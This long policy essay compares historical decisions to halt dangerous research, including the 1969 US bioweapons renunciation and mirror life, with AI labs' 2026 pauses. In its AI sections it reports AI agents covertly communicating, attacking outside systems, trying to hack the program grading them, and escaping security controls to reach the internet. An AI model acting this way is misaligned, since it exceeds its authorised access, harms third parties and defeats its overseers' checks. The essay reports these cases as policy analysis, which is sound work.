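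Governments can also make builders share a danger by law. Charo pointed out that strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they weren't careless, forces them to consider costs that would otherwise fall on strangers. Lawyers had frightened the biologists at Asilomar with the prospect of such liability. Strict liability works best for accidents whose damages a laboratory or its insurer could afford to pay, but no laboratory could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

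## How much is given up by stopping?

Sceptics say that frightened developers stop only when they would give up little by doing so. If the sceptics are right, the 1974 moratorium is a poor guide to how people will act when they have a fortune, a war or a career at stake.

Some more rough arithmetic shows why cost matters. Leave out the rival this time, and let B be the benefit that builders expect if nothing goes wrong. Let p again be the chance of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. Giving up the technology for good is better when:

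**p/(1 − p) > B/L**

If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the benefit is good, developers should stop once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 1 per cent. If the benefit is almost nothing, a tiny risk is enough to justify stopping. So when developers gave up nothing by stopping, their decision is weak evidence of strong fear.

A delay gives up only part of B. Suppose each year of delay reduces B by 5 per cent, and a seven-month pause is long enough to learn whether the danger is real. The pause then gives up about 3 per cent of B, so it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above about 3 in 10,000. This helps explain why the biologists of 1974 could agree on a pause.

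### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill, and limit its research to defence. By then the American programme had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis.

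The process began in April 1969, when Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a study because he expected growing criticism of chemical and biological weapons. The Vietnam War was feeding that criticism, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified papers.

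In October, National Security Council staff summarised the arguments in preparation for a meeting of senior officials. They called germ weapons "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be sure of confining the effects even to a large target area, and unreliable, because the effects were hard to predict. The weapons were also poorly suited to retaliation, because detecting an attack, launching a counterattack and infecting the enemy's population would all take time. In an all-out nuclear war, they would probably be redundant. Milder agents seemed useful only for striking first at an unprepared enemy that could not hit back.

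The staff also noted that the weapons were fairly cheap and that virtually any industrial nation could make them. Replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year. A rich country with nuclear weapons has a good reason to discourage cheap weapons, because they help weaker states most. The staff did not spell out that argument in their summary.

They said that keeping a full arsenal would be politically "unacceptable" and that even research on offensive weapons would do serious political damage. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, supported limiting research to defence. The Chiefs were expected to want lethal agents as a possible deterrent and milder ones for targets such as landing beaches. When the National Security Council met a week before the announcement, it focused on chemical rather than biological weapons, according to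 the State Department's annotated list of the documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

In notes for the October meeting, which the State Department has published as *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger's advisers also pointed out that the country "could move quickly" to make the weapons again if it kept a research base and the existing factory in readiness. Nixon went further than stopping production. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years and signed the treaty banning the weapons in 1972. However, the CIA secretly kept a small stock, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975. Wampler suggests that such revelations helped to motivate the Soviet programme, but they came about four years after Soviet leaders had approved it.

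### How much did fear count?

The advisers recognised that germ weapons were dangerous, but they treated the danger mainly as a military defect. A weapon that might spread beyond its target is both frightening and useless to a general. A warning about spread in a memo can therefore reflect either fear or a lack of interest in the weapon, and nothing in the October papers suggests that officials were deeply worried about their own stockpile.

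They feared a secret attack, which they thought could kill a large part of the American population, but they thought that having germ weapons would neither prevent one nor help them respond. So R, the loss from letting a rival have the weapon alone in the earlier inequality, was close to zero, and stopping was the better choice even if the Soviet Union went ahead. At about that time, Soviet leaders chose what Zilinskas calls "essentially the opposite".

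Some scientists pressed for more than a budget cut. A panel of the president's science advisers had recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological weapons completely and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, passed this on to Kissinger in October 1969. He also wanted plenty of publicity for the decision, to overcome public "skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, sent him studies arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited use. Both men advised the government from outside the weapons programme, and the people who had built the weapons did not ask to stop.

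Nixon took the advice about publicity. He made the announcement at Fort Detrick, the centre of the programme, and the next day told Kissinger to remind the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which suggests neither considered it a great sacrifice.

Public fear probably mattered more than official fear, since it helped make the weapons a political liability. But it met little resistance, because the generals did not think germ weapons could win a war. Little in the record suggests that protest alone would have ended the programme if they had.

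### The weapons Nixon kept

The same review covered chemical weapons, where the sceptics have their best evidence. The United States had about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents. Nearly half was mustard, an old agent that the Defense Department wanted to destroy. The department thought the rest was useful for deterring a Soviet chemical attack in Europe. Nixon reaffirmed the American policy of not using lethal chemical weapons first, but kept a stock for retaliation.

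Tear gas was more valuable still, because American troops were using it in Vietnam. The National Security Council staff wrote that using the gas with lethal weapons had made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties. They also warned that many countries considered this use a breach of the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against chemical and biological warfare. Nixon agreed to submit the treaty to the Senate, but his government would not accept that the treaty covered tear gas, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

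Based on a single study, the president therefore gave up the weapons his generals could hardly use, kept a reserve of those they might need, and defended the one they were using. Military usefulness may not explain all of these choices. Chemical agents are easier to confine to a battlefield than biological ones, so there was less reason to fear them. Laird insisted on treating the two separately, and by December he was listing the "potential humanitarian dividends" of doing so. Still, the pattern closely matches what the sceptics would predict.

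### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses only one form of each for its main building materials. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made it, but some synthetic biologists had hoped to make a mirror bacterium.

But living things recognise one another largely by the shapes of molecules. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might therefore evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024). Natural predators of bacteria might not be able to control them either. The signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. They wrote that nobody should create such organisms without "compelling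 evidence for reassurance" (quoted in Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*).

That puts the burden of proof on the builders, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had asked only what precautions their work needed.

Some of the signatories gave up a goal they had been pursuing. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that colleagues had spent years working towards the technology. They had hoped, among other things, to use mirror bacteria to make mirror-image drugs, which natural enzymes break down much more slowly than ordinary drugs. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, enthusiasm faded as synthetic biologists discussed the plan with scientists in other fields. Similarly, Berg reconsidered in 1971 only after a call from Pollack.

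But the sacrifice was limited. The warning was about organisms that could reproduce, and chemists can already make mirror-image molecules without a living mirror cell. The organisms were also far off. The two signatories estimated 10 to 30 years, while the experts Asimov Press cites spoke of decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* adds that overcoming the technical obstacles would be very expensive. A scientist who abandons a project that might succeed in 2050 gives up an ambition and some preparatory work, but no existing product or income.

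### Where to draw the line

Hardly anyone seems to argue openly for building mirror bacteria. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the signatories do not believe anyone is still trying to build them. People disagree more about how soon they could be built and which steps towards building them should be off limits.

The United Nations' scientific advisory board said in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. According to the board, as quoted by BBC Science Focus, scientists have already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, and further progress could increase "the range of actors" able to try making it. These enzymes are also useful for research and perhaps for medicine, so their makers would lose far more from a rule that covered the enzymes than from a ban on mirror cells, which no one has made.

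The policy proposals reflect this difficulty. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggested starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which might lead to firmer action by governments. It thought regulating the tools needed more discussion. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), recommends moving faster. Because laws and treaties take so long, it would have the United States start on them alongside quicker measures. It also advises against relying much on defences that could be ready if prevention failed.

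There have also been many meetings. The signatories now work through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the US National Academies for a workshop on the science and its risks and benefits. The National Academies published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

The firmest step so far came in July 2026, when the US government's new policy on dangerous research, which covers only federal money, ruled out funding the creation of mirror organisms if they could seriously harm society. This ban came about 19 months after the warning. Critics of the flu experiments had asked for limits in 2014 and waited 12 years for a ban, which came in the same document. Scientists already had laboratories, grants and reputations invested in flu research. If the signatories are right that nobody was trying to build mirror bacteria, no one lost a grant when funding for them was banned. Other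 differences matter too, especially the change of government in 2025, but the gap is large, and the sceptics would have predicted that the flu ban would take longer.

### Looking for a dear stop

The table sets these two cases beside the other stops.

| Stop | What people gave up | How dear it was |
|---|---|---|
| Rotblat leaves Los Alamos, 1944 | His place on the project | Dear for him, negligible for the project |
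| US biological weapons, 1969 | A working arsenal | Cheap, because officials doubted its value |
| Berg's postponed experiment, 1971 | One promising experiment | Uncertain then, small in the end |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment for about seven months | Cheap for the field, dearer for a few laboratories |
| Flu researchers' halt, 2012–13 | One line of work for about a year | Moderate for a few laboratories |
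| Suspended US gain-of-function projects, from 2025 | More than a year's work | Dear for the researchers, who did not choose it |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | A distant goal and some years of preparation | Cheap so far |

When developers chose together to stop, they never gave up very much. They came closest to giving up something large in 1949, when Oppenheimer's committee advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them. Rotblat gave up a lot, but he acted alone. When stopping does mean giving up a lot, people other than the developers usually impose it. For example, opponents of nuclear power have stopped reactors that would have produced a great deal of electricity.

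This supports the sceptics up to a point, but their claim becomes impossible to refute if they treat every stop as proof that the builders had little to lose. The fair way to judge what builders gave up is by what they could have known when they stopped. In 1971 Berg could not know that he would share a Nobel Prize nine years later, and he had to accept that a rival might do his experiment first. He therefore gave up more than it seems in hindsight, though still only one experiment.

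Developers can also give up less by stopping only part of their work. The 1974 signatories listed only a few experiments to halt and promised an early meeting. The mirror-life group did not ask for a halt to work on mirror-image molecules. Both groups gave up the work that frightened them most and kept nearly all of the benefit. The sceptics are right that this was easier than giving up the whole field, but finding a limit that colleagues would respect took care, and someone had to be afraid enough to look for one.

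### Is early restraint cheap because it is early?

How much developers give up by stopping depends more on what they expect to gain than on what they have already spent. The United States gave up little when it ended its germ weapons program after 25 years of work. It would have given up much more by stopping work on the atomic bomb in 1942, before most of the spending, because the physicists believed they might lose the war. Mirror life does suggest that stopping early is easier, since nobody has a factory to close.

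Most technologies still become harder to stop over time, because the expected gains become more definite and more people depend on the technology. For example, Herbert Boyer signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, and two years later he helped found Genentech, which used the technique to make drugs. Genentech sold shares to the public in 1980, so a moratorium that year would have had to stop a listed company as well as academic researchers.

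Stopping early is difficult because the evidence is weakest then. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium, for example, without making one. People who stop early must therefore rely on arguments and may well give up something harmless, though that mistake is tolerable when little is at stake.

An early promise may also become harder to keep. If the UN board is right, each advance in mirror-image chemistry will make a mirror cell cheaper to attempt, and a drug company may one day see a profit in making one. Most of the people tempted then will not be among the 38 who signed the warning. Kalra and colleagues want work on laws and treaties to start now because that work is slow. It should also be easier to agree on them before any company or government has mirror bacteria it wants to keep.

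## What AI developers' fear has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, exist partly because their founders feared AI. For years that fear mostly gave them a reason to build AI. In 2026 both companies also stopped some of their work more than once and asked for limits that would bind their rivals too.

### Founded out of fear

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Szilard had used much the same argument about Germany in 1939. Altman also proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by some kind of non-profit.

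The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, so Altman was not writing for the public. The email is good evidence that fear of a rival helped to start the company. But Altman also suggested paying the staff like people at a successful start-up, so fear was never the only motive.

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping the company under non-profit control, quotes Altman as saying in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". It also quotes Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, as saying the goal was for artificial general intelligence to go well, whoever built it. On that view, OpenAI could in principle have fulfilled its purpose without building anything.

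Altman had told Musk that nobody could stop AI. By 2023 OpenAI's reasoning had changed. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said that stopping AI forever was impossible, and also undesirable because the benefits would be so great. It also promised to act as if the risks were existential, meaning that they could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, before he left to found Anthropic (Big Technology, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei described the choice Anthropic's founders faced. If careful people refused to build AI, the world would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would get the technology, but building it too fast would be reckless. He hoped that a successful, careful company would push its competitors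 to be careful too, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he admits to a "real tension", because a company has most influence over its rivals when it leads, and leading speeds up the whole field. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has conceded the main point. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to lead the race on safety, and that this draws other companies into both races.

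Amodei gave this account five years after the founding, when his company was worth more than a trillion dollars, so it is weaker evidence of motive than Altman's email. He also has a personal reason to want AI, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Nobody can know how fast Google would have moved without these two competitors, but it is hard to believe they slowed Google down.

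### The letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

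No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Two months later he and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the most capable systems improved each year, and that the world would eventually need an international authority with the power to inspect those systems.

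Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. When he launched it in July, he said he would pause AI if he could but did not think a pause was realistic. Bengio, another prominent signatory, responded to the same fear by turning his research towards safety. They may have responded differently partly because Musk had the money to compete.

Amodei still defends the decision not to pause. In September 2026 he called the letter premature because the models of 2023 could not act coherently for long, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he compared studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about what safety researchers could have learned in six months, but it does not address the other purpose of a pause, which was to give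 governments time to agree on rules before the companies had more to lose.

### Promises to stop, and a promise dropped

Anthropic adopted a conditional pause instead of a general one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels based on US laboratory biosafety levels. If a model reached a level for which Anthropic lacked safeguards, the company was to weaken the model or delay its release until the safeguards were in place.

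The policy had an early test in February 2025. Safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, he ordered more tests. They took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, so Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision "painful". The delay did the company little harm, but he could not have known that when he ordered the tests.

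In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, which makes the promise weakest when competition is closest. By June Anthropic was offering to slow down if every rival did the same. The technology newsletter Tech Trenches dismissed this offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

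Anthropic nevertheless delayed a major model in those months. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He wrote this months after the decision, and outsiders have to rely on his estimate of the lead lost. Still, four months is the longest delay either company has claimed.

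### Pauses after an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents were meant to work separately, but La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and found that agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

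On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had moved resources to safety. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that for two weeks it paused the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. This was narrower than the complete stop suggested by headlines such as that of Harrison Dupré (2026), *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far.

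In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff at a meeting about a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. A company in that position gives up less by slowing down, because it can use the freed machines to serve customers.

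The second pause came later that month. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model got around security controls and gained access to the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools such as web browsers. It said it would resume once it had better safeguards. This pause was broader than the August one and had no fixed end. In November the company said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guessed that OpenAI's safety problems had set it back by about six weeks.

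On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks and systems it was authorized to work on. These results led to the decision before any customer had the model, which is how safety testing is supposed to work.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei called the incidents similar to OpenAI's but less serious, and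 blamed them partly on faulty training environments that the company had failed to filter out.

In September, Amodei said he wanted the whole industry to slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to follow. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on, and an attempt at co-ordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which let outsiders check its work but did not slow it. Altman agreed with the plan and promised to admit evaluators too.

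### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

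Amodei announced other limits on the same day. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, those more capable than any available, until it could detect misuse better. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. Anthropic must now wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

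| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After an incident** | | | |
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins at three organisations during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
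| OpenAI, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Open-ended when announced |
| **In advance** | | | |
| Anthropic, February | The company's own decision | Release of Mythos | About four months |
| OpenAI, September | Poor results in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
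| Anthropic, by November | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Until detection improves |

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The delay would count as restraint, but a modest form of it, because it affects only one stage of work on one model and the company can end it at any time.

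Amodei rejects a complete stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be safe, or of how Amodei would notice if he were wrong.

Dearnaley defends slowing down without stopping. He says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at 15 to 25 per cent. Suppose things would go well 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic built the technology quickly, and 60 per cent if a rival did. Building then carries a 20 per cent risk. The risk from stopping is 40 per cent multiplied by the chance that a rival goes ahead. Leaving the benefits aside, stopping is better only if that chance is below 50 per cent, and with several rivals it is surely higher. But the result depends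 on Anthropic being the safer builder, and every competitor can believe that of itself.

### What kept running

Anthropic kept releasing and selling models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, updates to its strongest models, followed on 9 November. Ten days later the company sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

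The report also gives METR's estimate, based on internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it had the year before. A delay to pretraining also does not stop all progress, since researchers can keep improving models they have already trained.

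Google did not obviously slow down either. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when it brought out Gemini 4 Neon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says Neon ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker is a weak source that mostly reposts other people's articles, so the count may be wrong. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process whose speed Amodei wants to limit. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, had backed Amodei's first essay within days, so a developer can share the fear and support common limits while still releasing models.

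### What OpenAI proposed on the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. They therefore proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. At the first limit, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

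OpenAI prefers to set the limits in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. It calls perplexity the nearest thing to a model's IQ and has begun to publish its own figures. But Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from some methods, such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal names nobody to verify compliance, sets no penalty and gives governments no particular role. It provides for less oversight than OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which called for an international inspector.

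OpenAI reasonably argued for common rules because it had paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories met comparable standards. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and it invited every leading laboratory to make the same commitment. Like Anthropic's promise to stop if safety proves impossible, this commitment binds a company only if that company decides the condition has been met.

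### What the sceptics say

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. As quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, he argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of audits and evaluators but companies making many small models could not. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length but did not discuss controlling the officials who could switch it off.

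The charge gained some support in October, when a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than no law, given how much state law it would have overridden. By 30 November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz, often a critic, strongly agreed. A company that only wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask that states be free to add more, although expensive rules could still protect Anthropic from smaller competitors.

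Others question the timing. Amodei published his first essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and his second 11 days after they began trading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. He objected less to the warnings than to letting the industry regulate itself, and thought Amodei was not the right person to set the pace even if his concern was genuine.

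Tech Trenches makes the most specific criticism, which is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company had also already disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, listing it among the business risks in the document it filed before the share sale. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule really did change, since a false statement in such a document can bring legal penalties. The filing is probably the best evidence that the delay is real, though it does not show what Anthropic gave up by delaying. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

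Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence of whether investors saw the pause as a great sacrifice, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly".

The embedded evaluators were meant to settle questions like these. Amodei conceded that in Anthropic's reports on its own models "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Both companies have let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access Amodei promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

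Some people inside the companies think the pauses are much too small. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of that report.

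Opposition also came from people who benefit from fast AI development. Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use to train their models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei in 2025 for supporting limits on chip sales to China, limits that Amodei still calls for in his 2026 plan. Their dispute was more about export limits than pauses, but both would reduce Nvidia's sales.

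Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the September essay and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Chinese critics called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and an attempt to hold their country back.

On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Two months later Amodei wrote that only a law could make every company comply. In early December, 11 weeks after his first essay, there was still no new law.

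## Which of the conditions hold for advanced AI

The companies that paused in 2026 did so briefly, and each could resume when it chose. A longer halt that included their rivals would be much harder to arrange. Five conditions made it easier for developers to stop in the older cases: they expected rivals to stop too and could check whether they did, they could measure the danger, they would have suffered the harm themselves, a few people controlled the money or materials, and they gave up little by stopping.

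No group of developers had all five conditions. The biologists of 1974 could not yet measure the danger, and Nixon gave up biological weapons with no way to check on the Soviet Union. Restraint is therefore possible when a condition is missing, but AI developers lack several.

| Condition | Verdict for AI | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are expected to stop too and can be checked | Mostly fails | Companies are only months apart, and no agreement lets the United States and China inspect each other's training |
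| The danger can be measured | Holds in part | Tests catch some bad behaviour, but nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe |
| The danger would fall on the builders as well | Holds for misaligned AI, less so for misuse | A system beyond human control would threaten its makers too, while the victims of misuse would mostly be strangers |
| Few hands hold the money or materials | Holds for chips, fails for money | A handful of companies make the best chips, but private investors pay for the work |
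| Stopping is cheap | Fails, except for short or narrow pauses | AI earns money at every stage, and a company that stops may lose its lead |

Misaligned AI would clearly endanger its developers too, but that alone may not make them stop. The Manhattan Project physicists feared a fire that would have killed everyone, and they kept working on the bomb while they investigated the risk. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing in November that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over AI a thousand times more capable than people. Meta is one of the companies developing such systems.

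### Would rivals stop too?

Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes each of them afraid to stop alone. Having several rivals makes stopping harder. If a developer has four rivals who decide independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of carrying on, the chance that at least one carries on is 76 per cent. By the race inequality, a developer who saw a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe 100 times as bad as losing the race would stop if it faced only one of these rivals, but would build if it faced all four.

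If all the companies stopped together, none would lose its place. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Common standards could help these three predict each other's actions, but would be little help in predicting those of companies that did not join.

China is a harder problem. It held its first high-level talks with the United States on the dangers of AI in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four people who were there, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials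 naturally see an American proposal for limits as "a trap". Soviet officials had reacted similarly to Nixon's renunciation. Even so, in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed the US and Chinese governments and helped revive their talks. In September they agreed to a regular dialogue and planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Australia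 said that an OpenAI agent had already breached a government health data portal there. But Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to share.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. In his view, the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

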